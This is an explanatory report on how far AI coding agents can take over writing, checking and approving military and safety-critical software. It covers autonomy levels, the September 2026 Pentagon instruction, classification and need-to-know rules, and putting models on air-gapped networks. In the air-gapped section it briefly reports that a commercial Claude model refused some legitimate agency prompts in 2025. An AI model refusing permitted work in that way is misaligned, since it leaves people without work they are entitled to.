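# AI-written code in military and safety-critical software: why people may stay in the process longer, and what evidence authorities would require

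## Who writes, checks and answers for critical software

Safety-critical software is software whose failure could kill or injure people or cause grave damage. It runs the brakes of cars, the control surfaces of airliners, radiotherapy machines and the shutdown systems of nuclear reactors. Much military software is safety-critical too. Some military programs couldn't directly hurt anyone but still need special care, because they handle secrets or because an operation depends on them. The organisations that build such software have long worked under rules about who checks the code and who signs for it, and those rules were developed for human programmers.

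Language models now write a large part of the ordinary code at some technology companies, mostly as coding agents, which plan a task, edit files, and run commands and tests over many steps. One prediction is that these agents will take over most coding in the coming years, but that people will stay in the process longer in military and safety-critical work. Such a person is usually called a "human in the loop", meaning someone who must act before code can advance. The term covers three jobs, writing the code, checking it and approving it, and an organisation could automate any one of them years before the others.

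### One change to a brake controller

In an invented but ordinary case, a carmaker wants its anti-lock brake controller to detect a failed wheel-speed sensor in 50 milliseconds instead of the current 100. The controller reads the speed of each wheel and eases the brake pressure when a wheel is about to lock. If a sensor fails, the controller has to detect the failure and fall back to plain braking.

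That wish becomes a *requirement*, a statement of what the software must do that is precise enough to check later. In this case, the requirement is that if a sensor gives no valid reading for 50 milliseconds, the controller shall stop anti-lock control on that wheel and light the warning lamp. The program runs one cycle every 5 milliseconds and counts bad readings in a row, so an engineer only has to change the limit from 20 to 10.

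In a *review*, a second person reads the change against the requirement and looks for side effects, for example in another part of the program that uses the same limit to time a different sensor. In a *test*, an engineer runs the program and compares the result with the requirement, here by cutting the sensor signal on a test bench and measuring how long the lamp takes to light. Reviews and tests are both forms of verification, which means showing that the output of a development step meets its requirements. In an *approval*, a named person with the authority to release the software looks at the evidence, decides that it is enough for this use, and takes responsibility for the release. This makes clear who is accountable for the code, even if the approver learns nothing new about it.

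Now suppose that on rough roads a worn connector interrupts the signal for 60 milliseconds at a time. The old controller kept working through such gaps, but the new one switches off anti-lock braking just when the driver needs it. The code meets the requirement and passes every test, but the requirement is wrong. A coding agent could have made the edit in seconds without a mistake, and an AI reviewer that only compared the edit with the requirement would have found nothing. To catch the error, someone had to know that worn connectors can cause such gaps.

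A working group on AI in the Pentagon's software development separates the three jobs in a similar way. In Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, the group sets out six levels of autonomy, and a team chooses one for each task. "Merging" a change means adding it to the shared main copy of the code.

| Level | What the AI may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Give advice only | Decides and writes independently |
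| 1 | Draft code | Reviews the draft and applies it by hand |
| 2 | Propose a change with a test plan | Approves or rejects it |
| 3 | Run commands inside a closed-off environment | Monitors, reviews outputs, can undo |
| 4 | Submit a finished change with evidence | Reviews it and alone may merge it |
| 5 | Merge and deploy | Watches for exceptions |

The AI takes over drafting as early as level 1, but a person keeps the authority to merge until level 5. The group recommends levels 1 and 2 for broad use and advises most teams against level 5. It suggests that teams handling more sensitive data start at level 0 or 1. It holds whoever reviews and approves AI-generated work accountable for it. On contracted work, Code.mil traces that accountability through government officials, such as contracting officers and program managers, rather than through the contractor's individual developer.

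Checking could also be automated before writing. Code.mil's *Leading Practices for Code Completion and Generation*, still marked as a draft, would keep generative AI from writing executable logic for safety-critical or mission-critical software but would let it critique logic that people wrote. The draft names GPT-4 and Code Llama as examples of current models, so it reflects experience with much weaker tools. Part of the case for this order still holds with better tools, however. An AI author can introduce a new fault, whereas an AI reviewer that misses a fault leaves the product no worse than before, provided that nobody drops a human check because of it.

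### AI that writes code and AI inside the product

The agent's work ends once it has changed 20 to 10, and the car leaves the factory with an ordinary program and no AI in it. A different car might carry a neural network that uses camera images to estimate whether a pedestrian is in the road. That network is a learned component, a trained model that runs inside the finished product.

The two call for different evidence. With the ordinary program, an engineer can point to the lines that carry out the requirement, read them, and test them on either side of the limit, with nine bad readings and then with ten. The file behaves the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. AI authorship does raise doubts about the development process, because the model may have misread the requirement and then written tests that share the misreading, or nobody may understand the program well enough to repair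 it in ten years. The Code.mil draft calls for validation of code whoever or whatever wrote it, and for a record of the prompt and model behind each generated piece.

The pedestrian detector's behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers produced by training, and no lines of code correspond to "recognise a pedestrian". The evidence therefore has to come from the training data, measured error rates in rain and darkness, and the limits that the rest of the car places on what the detector can trigger. A regulator may have good reasons to keep learned components out of a brake system and still have no objection to a brake program written by an AI. Approving that program would give the regulator no evidence about the detector.

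### How far ordinary software has gone

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and sells the coding agent whose output it is counting, reports some of the highest shares of AI-written code. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, citing the company's share filing, puts the September 2026 figure at more than 90% of code contributions. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the May figure counts lines merged to production and the filing does not define a contribution, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out. Anthropic also concedes in the filing that no third party has verified several of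 its internal metrics.

The share of Google's new code written by AI rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* describes that code as reviewed by human developers, while Keegan's *75%* quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying it is "approved by engineers". Approval differs from review because an engineer can approve a change either after reading every line or by relying on automated tests. The percentage does not show how much of the code was approved each way.

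By October 2026, Pichai no longer focused on the share of code written by AI. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question* reports that he pointed instead to the first four weeks after Google launched Argon, its newest AI system for coding, when engineers submitted 30% more changes and reversed about a third fewer. A drop in reversals is better evidence of quality than the share of lines AI wrote, but four weeks is a short time and, as Mint notes, the figures do not isolate the effect of AI.

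AI's share of code looks lower elsewhere. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of their 2025 code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). A study in *Science*, which Fortune (2026) reported in January, classed about 29% of the Python functions it examined from the United States on the code-hosting site GitHub as AI-written. None of these figures is specific to safety-critical or military code.

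The percentages all concern writing code, but AI has begun to check it too. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can be merged. The company estimates from a retrospective analysis that such reviews would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, claims that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase and describes one proposed change that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Probably no single engineer holds all of an airliner's software in mind either, but its parts have human owners whom an approver can ask.

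The most detailed public case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept occurring in the old version. The port took 11 days in May 2026, with one engineer in charge and about 64 instances of Claude working at the peak. For each piece, one instance wrote the new code, at least two others checked it for faults without seeing the first instance's reasoning, and another made the corrections. The translation itself took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and none of it compiled at first. Most of the remaining time was spent getting the code to compile and pass its tests. Sumner estimates that three engineers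 who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a model the company had not yet released.

The three jobs were divided in Bun's rewrite much as they are in the brake example. Claude wrote the code. Claude and an existing test suite did most of the checking, with over a million individual checks on each of three operating systems, though Sumner also read much of the old and new code side by side and confirmed that the tests were actually running. Sumner alone approved the code and merged it. By his own account, he was then confident enough to commit to the rewrite but not to release it.

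Nineteen known regressions followed, meaning things that had stopped working, and the team has fixed them all. One came from a step that the old program carried out inside an internal self-check. Rust leaves that kind of self-check out of the version that users receive, so the step was missing there and the fault did not appear in the developers' version.

For a JavaScript tool, nineteen repaired faults in a port of half a million lines is a good record. A carmaker could not accept the same record for brake software, because it would learn of some of the faults from crashes. Bun's team also had a working program whose behaviour the new one only had to match, and a huge test suite already written, which the makers of a new controller lack. Their checking is also hard to reconcile with the rule of independence in critical work, which requires that whoever verifies a piece of work did not produce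 it. The reviewing instances of Claude had their own context and caught real bugs, including memory errors that the compiler had not flagged, but they were copies of the model that wrote the code and may well miss the same things.

### What stands between this and critical work

Several barriers could hold back this way of working. Secrecy rules limit what an AI tool may read, and an agent cannot safely change code that it cannot see. Many military networks have no connection to the internet, so the model has to run inside them, and an official has to accept the security risk. Safety authorities expect more evidence as the possible harm from a program rises, including evidence about how the code was written. Engineers who want to skip a check because a tool produced the output must first show that the tool can be trusted, which is hard when a model can give two different answers to the same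 request. The worst failures may be so rare that no practical amount of testing would reveal them. The supply of competent reviewers is another barrier. Human review has become a bottleneck even at Anthropic, where AI agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. If reviewers cannot keep up with the volume, the working group warns in Code.mil, the human in the loop provides "compliance theater, not assurance". A shortage of reviewers gives an organisation reason to accept less AI-written code, but also to have machines do the checking.

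## What US military rules let an AI coding tool read and write

Before a coding agent can change a program, it has to read it, usually along with documents that explain what the program is for. With military code, even this reading raises a legal question, because whatever the agent reads goes to the computers that run its model, and the secrecy rules cover those computers as well as the person using the agent.

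### Who may see military code

Military information is *classified* when an official has judged that its release would damage national security. The grades, from lowest to highest, are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Under the Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), only senior officials who hold the authority in writing may classify a fact for the first time. They record their decisions in a *classification guide*, which covers a weapon or program item by item. A guide might list a missile's length as unclassified and its maximum range as Secret, with the reason and the date the secrecy ends, usually within 25 years. Everyone else applies the guide, so an engineer who types the range into a code comment makes the file Secret.

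A person with a Secret clearance may read a Secret file only if their own work requires the information, a condition called *need-to-know*. An engineer who works on one missile normally has no need-to-know for another missile's seeker, and the two sets of files are kept in folders with different permissions. A model connected to an agency's whole document store can undo that separation, because it may answer a person's question using a file that person isn't allowed to open. Fortune (2026) describes a handful of companies that help defence and intelligence agencies use language models without exposing information in this way. Nicolas Chaillan, whose platform Ask Sage serves thousands of Pentagon teams, estimates the market at about $2 billion, though he sells in that market himself.

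Much military code is unclassified but still not public. *Controlled technical information* is unclassified technical data with a military or space use, which organisations may share only under set protections. The main current rules on military software are in *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), from the Department of War (the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense). Under these rules, code with a specific military or space use is controlled technical information from the start, as are its build scripts, test data and design documents. Any system that holds any of this material must give it at least moderate protection, the middle of three grades, against both disclosure and tampering.

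Export rules also apply. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern American arms exports, cover technical data and software for those arms, and showing such data to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. A contractor could break the rules without sending anything abroad, for instance if a foreign engineer at the AI company could read prompts containing such data. The Department of War mentions export controls only in passing, as one reason not to publish a program as open source, so contractors have to work out from the export rules how they apply to AI tools.

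In March 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees how federal agencies handle protected information, issued a notice on how its rules apply to AI. The notice (ISOO, 2026) prohibits agency staff from entering classified or controlled unclassified information, which includes controlled technical information, into AI systems that connect to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to environments without the right accreditation. Taken literally, the loosely worded ban on anything "Internet-enabled" would exclude even a well-protected government cloud service. That is probably not the intention, since the notice also advises agencies to assess each system with their security and technology staff.

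ISOO also describes systems that take in outside information but keep whatever the user enters inside a set boundary, and considers them better at protecting the user's data. A coding agent that consults public documentation while working on military code could be one of these systems, as long as its web searches do not include any of the code.

### Harmless facts that add up to a secret

Suppose a missile's test schedule gives its battery life as 60 seconds, and a comment in the guidance code gives its average speed as 900 metres per second. The classification guide for this invented missile marks both figures as unclassified but the maximum range as Secret. Anyone with both files can multiply 900 by 60 and conclude that the missile cannot steer beyond 54 kilometres.

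The Department of Defense's manual calls this *classification by compilation*. Unclassified items can together reveal something classified, and several Secret items can together become Top Secret. The manual says officials should avoid classifying a collection merely because it puts a lot of information in one place. The combination has to reveal something that the separate parts do not. The missile example qualifies because the two files together reveal the range, which neither contains.

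An engineer who tests batteries may never open the guidance code. An agent told to find everything that affects flight time could open both the battery and guidance files within a minute and put the range in a comment or in the summary of its change. It would then have accidentally created a Secret file on a system approved only for unclassified work. An engineer with a good search tool could make the same mistake, but agents read far more files per task than people do.

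The manual relies on classifying officials to foresee dangerous combinations and write them into the guide, but they probably cannot foresee every combination an agent might assemble. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) advises reviewing an AI system's output, at least each time the system comes up for re-authorisation, and considering whether the system now belongs in a higher security category. A periodic review may reveal that an agent has been producing Secret text, but only after the fact. The tailoring guide adds almost nothing else about classification except a reminder that existing policies apply to AI in the most closely held intelligence work.

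### The status of a model trained on classified code

When an agent reads a file, the text enters the model's working context and is not kept after the session ends, except in any logs. Training on a file changes the numbers that make up the model. Nobody can then identify and delete the numbers that hold that file, and language models can sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word. This makes it hard to decide what classification level a model should have after it has trained on Secret code.

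The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires a model developed with classified data to be classified at least as highly as that data. The model's developers must also consider whether the aggregation of material calls for a higher classification.

Neither ISOO's notice nor the Department of War's instruction settles the point for the United States, but existing American rules probably lead to much the same result. Executive Order 13526, on which the classification system rests, treats classified information as still classified when somebody restates it or generates it in a new form, and a model that can reproduce Secret code seems to fit that description. It is less clear how to treat a model that has learned only habits from the code, such as the order in which guidance engineers run their checks. A classifying official would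 have to decide whether such a model contains anything Secret, and it is hard to see what test would prove that nobody could extract more from it.

According to The Decoder, until March 2026 models on classified networks could read classified data but could not be trained on it. The Pentagon was then discussing secure environments where AI companies would train military versions of their models on such data, and it planned to try unclassified data first. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only with a clearance. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, did not expect such training to make secrets public. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, he worried that one model serving the whole department could reveal information to people inside it who lack the right access.

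This is the need-to-know problem again, but folder permissions cannot solve it here. If a model has trained on the code of ten secret programs, its users may need access to all ten. Training a separate copy for each program would avoid this but lose much of the benefit of pooling the code. The alternative is to keep secret code out of training and let the agent fetch files as needed, using the permissions of the engineer who gave it the task. This looks sufficient for most coding, since coding agents routinely work on private code their models weren't trained on.

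### What the September 2026 instruction requires

The Department of War's Instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software*, took effect on 8 September 2026. It covers all software throughout its life, except software the department funds as research or prototyping, which comes under the instruction if it moves into acquisition or operational use. The instruction binds the department's own organisations, so it applies to contractors mainly through their contracts.

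Paragraph 3.6, on AI in software development, lets engineers enter non-public code, configuration scripts, schematics or documentation into a generative AI tool only if the tool is on the department's own information systems and department personnel are approved to use it. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, links the rule to officials' worry that sensitive information will leak through commercial tools.

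The rule's wording requires a department system, which is awkward for contractors, who often write military code on their own networks. Its drafters may have had those networks in mind, though, because the same paragraph cites another instruction on the security of outside systems that process the department's unclassified non-public information. A contractor that wants to run an approved model on its own servers would be wise to get the government's interpretation in writing.

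The Department of War adds further conditions for its proprietary software. The AI vendor must guarantee by contract that it will not share government data or prompts, or use them to train public models or any model outside the department. Officials must have formally authorised the tool and must be able to audit and monitor its use. These conditions do not stop the department from training its own models on its own code.

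The tool must also meet the cybersecurity requirements in the tailoring guide, although the Department of Defense presents the guide as advice and best practice and lets each organisation choose the measures that suit its system. But the system's owners must document any departures, and an official must still assess and authorise the system.

The Department of War treats whatever the agent produces as "unverified input", and the model's reputation may not count in the code's favour. The code, including any tests the AI wrote, must go through "the same or similar" review and security testing as code written by a person. Before the code joins the main codebase, reviewers must check it for security holes, safety implications, logical errors, subtle bugs and legal problems such as copied code. Developers remain fully accountable for all of it, and a human must review and approve any AI-generated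 change that affects a security- or safety-critical function.

Paragraph 3.5 lists the evidence that must accompany software on Department of War networks, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The department wants this evidence in machine-readable form. It includes a list of every component in the program (a *software bill of materials*), a verifiable history of where the code came from and how the team built it, and cryptographic proof that nobody has tampered with it since. There must also be evidence of security testing, and government testers must run periodic independent cybersecurity tests even where automation supplies much of the other evidence.

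For AI-assisted work, the team must also record in the evidence package the models, their versions and the significant datasets it used to generate or test the software. If someone later discovers that one version of a model tends to mishandle a certain kind of arithmetic, programs can look up which of their products were made or tested with it. The record is much less useful for understanding any single edit, because the instruction does not require teams to keep prompts and AI companies seldom publish full lists of their training data.

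The Department of War's guidance for software teams, *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain*, recommends storing prompts under version control like code and logging every prompt, model output and agent action. An investigator could use those logs to see what information the agent had when it made a mistake. Rerunning the prompt might not reproduce the mistake, since a model's answers can vary.

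### What the instruction leaves open

The requirement for human approval sets a minimum for the "risk-based review" that each organisation designs. The Department of War does not define "security-critical" or "safety-critical" in the instruction's glossary, so much depends on how a program classifies its own functions. The Pentagon has a separate safety standard for this, MIL-STD-882E. The instruction also does not require an independent reviewer, so the engineer who gave the agent its task could apparently review and approve the result, unless another rule forbids it.

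Changes to less critical functions need a review, but the instruction does not require a person to do it. A program that normally sends every change to a colleague would have to do much the same with AI-written changes, but one that already merges small changes automatically after tests and scans could apparently merge an agent's changes the same way. On the six-level autonomy scale in the Code.mil guidance, the instruction limits critical functions to level 4 or below, where only a person may merge, and leaves level 5 possible for other functions.

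Any of the department's organisations can request an exception to the instruction, including its paragraph on human approval. The instruction explains how to submit a request and leaves the details to an online portal, but it gives no criteria for granting an exception.

In the same instruction, the Department of War tells software teams to automate "to the greatest extent possible", to test and check compliance continuously instead of at a final gate, and to push decisions down to the lowest practical level. Automation that uses AI has to comply with paragraph 3.6, so the human approval is still required, but these passages may change what it involves. Even for mission-critical software, organisations must automate the production of assurance evidence as far as they can. The person who approves a critical change may therefore be reviewing machine-generated results, without having to read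 the code unless the program's own review rules require it.

The instruction's limits are also worded more strongly than its provisions on adoption. Organisations "should" use AI to modernise their software and "can" use it to automate development, but the data rule is a flat prohibition with one exception. The Department of War's guidance site adds a non-binding aim that AI should augment software teams, not replace them.

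### A change to a missile's guidance code

In a hypothetical example, a contractor maintains an air-to-air missile that is already in service. The seeker, the sensor in the missile's nose, sometimes loses the target briefly when the target releases decoy flares. The guidance module then steers towards the target's predicted position for a fixed time before ending the pursuit. The air force wants to extend that time, and the contractor wants a coding agent to change the module, improve the prediction formula and write new tests.

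The material's classification determines what the agent may read. In this case, the classification guide lists the persistence time as Secret, because an enemy who knew it would know how long a decoy must keep working. The programmers keep that value in a separate file, so the source code is unclassified.

| Material | Status | May the agent read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published textbooks on missile guidance | Public | Yes |
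| Guidance source code, build scripts and tests | Controlled technical information | Only through an approved tool on a department system |
| File with the real persistence time | Secret | Only through a tool authorised for Secret data |
| Seeker data for a different missile | Secret, and the engineer has no need-to-know | No, whatever network the tool runs on |

A tool approved for unclassified work can handle the source code if the team uses a dummy persistence time, such as one second. The contractor must also ensure the arrangement satisfies the export rules. Someone who knows the classification guide should check which folders the agent can search, because flight logs and battery data stored next to the code might reveal the range.

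The agent then writes the change and the tests, which pass with the dummy value. An engineer takes the code to a secret network, inserts the real value and runs the simulation again. Suppose the missile now overshoots. The log that shows why is Secret, so the engineer cannot pass it back to the agent on the unclassified side. Unless an approved model is available on the secret network, the engineer has to find the fault by hand or describe it to the agent without the numbers. In this case, the secrecy rules keep a person working as a programmer, even though no rule requires a human author.

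The evidence package for the new version has to identify the model, its version and the significant datasets, and include the component list, build history and security test results. If the team follows the guidance on tool chains, it also keeps the prompts and a log of the agent's actions. These records contain pieces of the guidance software's code, so the team has to protect them the same way it protects the code.

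The change affects a safety-critical function, because a guidance fault could send the missile towards a friendly aircraft. A human therefore has to review and approve it, though the instruction does not specify who. An engineer at the contractor would most likely review it first, and the government's program office would then decide whether to accept the delivery. The official who authorised the system has a separate interest in the change because, according to the Department of War's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, AI tools need their own authorisation, and AI-generated code and the files that steer an agent's behaviour must fit within the system's authorisation boundary. Government testers also evaluate the software, but they may accept validated results from automated tests as part of their evidence.

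If the same agent fixed a web page that the contractor uses to book its test range, the program could decide that automated checks were enough. If the missile were still a prototype under a research budget, the instruction would not yet apply to its guidance code either, but the classification rules would. The team might then keep no record of its models and have to reconstruct that record when the missile went into production.

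### The British rules

The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 mainly covers AI that works inside military systems or advises their users, and it does not mention coding agents. It excludes ordinary office tools when the material they produce carries little risk. Its closest provision to the American record of models covers products "such as documents, images etc." If AI helped make such a product, the product must state this clearly. If the product is high-risk, the person accountable for decisions based on it should also be able to find out how the AI was developed, used and assured. It is unclear whether "etc." includes source code.

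The UK Ministry of Defence keeps humans responsible for how its forces use AI, and forbids AI where the difficulty of assuring it creates too much risk. Unlike the US, it sets no specific minimum for approving AI-written changes. The ministry also tells teams to check whether foreign export controls on data, algorithms or models would stop them from maintaining or modifying a system, which could matter to a team that depends on an American model. A second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, may add detail, but AI Knowledge Tree's *JSP 936* lists it as unavailable to the public.

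### AI that manages classification

On 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot that could make the US data rules easier to work with. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that the department will begin a small deployment of ACME, an AI-aided classification system, within six months. The Air Force developed ACME, and the service's top civilian official will run the trial. If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become the single reference for all the department's original classification decisions.

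The current process is slow and largely manual. Hundreds of officials have the power to classify information. An August notice about ACME cited outdated documents, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. Under the Department of Defense's manual, officials need to review a classification guide only every five years, and they may take up to a year to add an urgent decision to it. They already have to supply a machine-readable copy of each guide, which an automated system could use.

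In the missile example, a reliable system of this kind could check each file before the agent opened it and flag the agent's output if it revealed the range. It could also find code that someone had marked Secret out of caution and propose a lower marking, so that a tool on an unclassified network could read it. The memo is not known to include any of these uses. The Pentagon did not immediately answer DefenseScoop's question about which AI models the pilot would use.

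Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could reduce misclassification and help information reach the people who need it. He also warned that AI could misclassify information faster than people do, and that an adversary could piece together secrets from material the system had released bit by bit. Compilation is likely to be the hardest problem for ACME, because a file-by-file check would pass both the battery schedule and the comment about speed.

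Even a perfect classifier would lift only some of the restrictions. Guidance code that loses its Secret marking is still controlled technical information, so an agent that reads it has to run on a department system with the department's approval.

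## Getting an AI model onto an isolated military network

The engineer whose missile overshot in simulation could give the secret log to a coding agent if an approved model ran on the secret network. That network is *isolated*, or air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet. Most commercial coding agents send every request to a model in the vendor's data centre, so they cannot work on such a network until somebody installs a model on it.

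### Impact levels

The Pentagon assigns cloud services *impact levels* (ILs) based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. IL4 and IL5 are for controlled unclassified information, with IL5 covering the more sensitive part, and IL6 is for data up to Secret. The Pentagon also uses the label IL7, but its meaning is less clear. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* describes it as a level for highly restricted data, while Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, describes IL6 and IL7 together as approved for information up to Secret.

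Users normally reach an IL5 service from the military's unclassified network, which has guarded links to the internet. A model can therefore pass IL5's demanding security review without crossing an air gap. In the missile example, an IL5 tool could read the guidance source code, but reading the Secret files would require an IL6 tool.

### From public release to a secret network

Suppose an AI company releases a model today and the missile program wants it on the secret network. The program first needs computers that can run it. A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights. If this model has 400 billion weights of one byte each, the file is 400 gigabytes. Loading it would take five graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the program would need more to hold the text that each session is working on. It could buy a server with eight processors and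 install it in a room approved for Secret work, or rent capacity from a cloud company that runs a separate data centre for secret data.

The supplier may need a clearance too. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects, took 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order, from a lawsuit over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, gives an unusually detailed public account of how a commercial model reaches military systems. Anthropic hands the finished model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then run security tests and their own evaluations. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic responds to their feedback but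 doesn't run or supervise the evaluation. This account rests on a declaration that Anthropic filed, though the government did not rebut it and relied on its description of the testing.

An official then decides whether to grant an *authorization to operate*, which formally accepts the security risk of running a system. Assessors report on the whole system, including the servers, user accounts, logs and the software around the model. The official can accept the remaining weaknesses for a set period, attach conditions, or refuse. For a cloud service, the Defense Information Systems Agency first issues a provisional authorization at a given impact level, so that each program doesn't have to reassess the entire service. The program's own official must still accept the risk of using the service with its data. Because these decisions concern security, a model that writes poor guidance code could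 still get an authorization.

Next, someone has to move the file across the gap. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how it does this for any particular model, but the usual methods for isolated networks are an approved drive or a one-way link that carries data only inward. On the internet side, an administrator scans the file and computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte. A colleague on the secret side computes the hash again and compares the two. Matching hashes prove that nobody changed the file on the way, but they would still match if the supplier's copy already contained something harmful.

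Once the model is running, administrators decide who may use it and what it may open, and they have to build need-to-know limits into the agent's permissions. They also decide whether the model may run commands and change files or only answer questions. A coding agent needs permission to run commands and change files, so a program could well authorize a model as a chat assistant long before it authorizes the same model as an agent.

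Most of these steps recur with each new version. The court found that Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model the way a vendor patches ordinary software. It has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, and the cloud providers and the department test that model before anyone may use it. The program keeps its servers and the supplier keeps its clearance, but the evaluation and transfer have to be repeated, and an official has to consider whether the existing authorization still holds.

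### What an agent loses inside

A coding agent with internet access can search the web for an unfamiliar error message. On an isolated network, the team can replace part of this with *retrieval*, in which a program searches an approved collection of documents and puts the relevant passages into the model's context. This works well for stable material such as the manual for the missile's processor. It is less useful for a compiler fault that other programmers discovered last week, because nobody has yet copied their discussion onto the network.

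Programs also rely on *packages*, ready-made code that developers download from public registries. An isolated network can keep a *mirror*, a local copy of the packages that the organisation has approved. Suppose the agent's model was trained on version 3 of a mathematics package, but the mirror holds version 2. The agent may call a function that version 2 lacks, and if it does, the code will fail to build. The agent can usually recover by reading the documentation in the mirror. If it needs version 3, someone can scan that version and carry it onto the network. A curated mirror also keeps the agent from installing a malicious package newly published to a public registry.

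Local copies do less to replace the vendor's support. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and the monitoring built into Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, records risk scores that the company cannot read. If the model starts to mishandle a certain kind of arithmetic in guidance code, the vendor will not notice. The military program has to find the pattern itself and may be unable to show the vendor the secret files that would explain it. The court describes a milder problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where a commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate prompts in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. On a secret network, the same fix could require another round of testing and transfer.

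One benefit of a frozen model for critical software is that its weights stay the same until the program replaces them, so the model version in the evidence package identifies exactly which model the agent used. A vendor's online service may change from week to week without the engineers noticing.

Computing capacity is harder to replace. An isolated network has only the processors installed on it and cannot rent more from a public cloud for a busy week. A missile program with one server might be able to run only a few agents at once, far fewer than the 64 or so that ported Bun, or might have to use a smaller model. The program could still use AI to help with a single fault, but it would struggle to run many rounds of automated review on every change.

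### Requests, agreements and tools in use

The Pentagon's main platform for commercial AI is GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the department added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three have cleared IL5. By then, more than 1.7 million people from a workforce of over 3 million had used the platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. That figure counts everyone who has ever opened it and doesn't show how many write software. The department presents its version of ChatGPT, called ChatGPT Mil, as a tool for planning, policy, logistics and administration. At launch, its core features were chat, files, projects and custom assistants.

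For programmers, the more relevant document is a call for AI coding tools that the Pentagon issued with the Army in February 2026. The Pentagon conceded that its developers lacked "standardized, enterprise-wide access" to such tools, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants AI-enabled coding tools for ‘tens of thousands’ of users*. It wanted assistants that work inside a code editor and agents that carry out several steps from the command line, with a built-in way to mark AI-written code. It also wanted to be able to run them on its own premises and on disconnected networks. But the stated minimum was IL5, so a product could meet it and still lack approval for Secret code. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced a winner by late November.

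Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified use in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection to bring their AI to classified IL6 and IL7 networks, and Oracle joined the same day. Federal News Network noted that nobody had said when the models would be available there.

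| Date | Event | Level | How far it had gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Claude clears the hurdles for classified networks | Classified, exact level not stated | Approved, then in use |
| June 2025 | Claude cleared for sensitive unclassified data | IL4 and IL5 | Authorization |
| December 2025 | GenAI.mil opens with Gemini | IL5 | In use |
| February 2026 | Call for coding tools, with an option for disconnected networks | IL5 as a minimum | Request only |
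| May 2026 | Eight companies agree to supply classified networks | IL6 and IL7 | Agreement, with no date for use |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT and Grok join GenAI.mil | IL5 | Authorized and in use |

The May agreements do not show that the models are in use. A company can sign an agreement before anyone has installed its model, and an authorized model may go unused because a program has no budget for processors. Most of the documented use on classified networks has also been chat. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the military used Claude there more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, in a few tightly controlled places on top of existing software.

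### How long the delay has been

The best-documented delay is ChatGPT's. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the deployment on 9 February, and it became available to department staff on 31 August, 203 days later. In mid-June the company still expected to start in "early July", according to Konkel and Kelley's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026). The launch came roughly eight weeks after that. Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) attributes the wait to "months of security testing".

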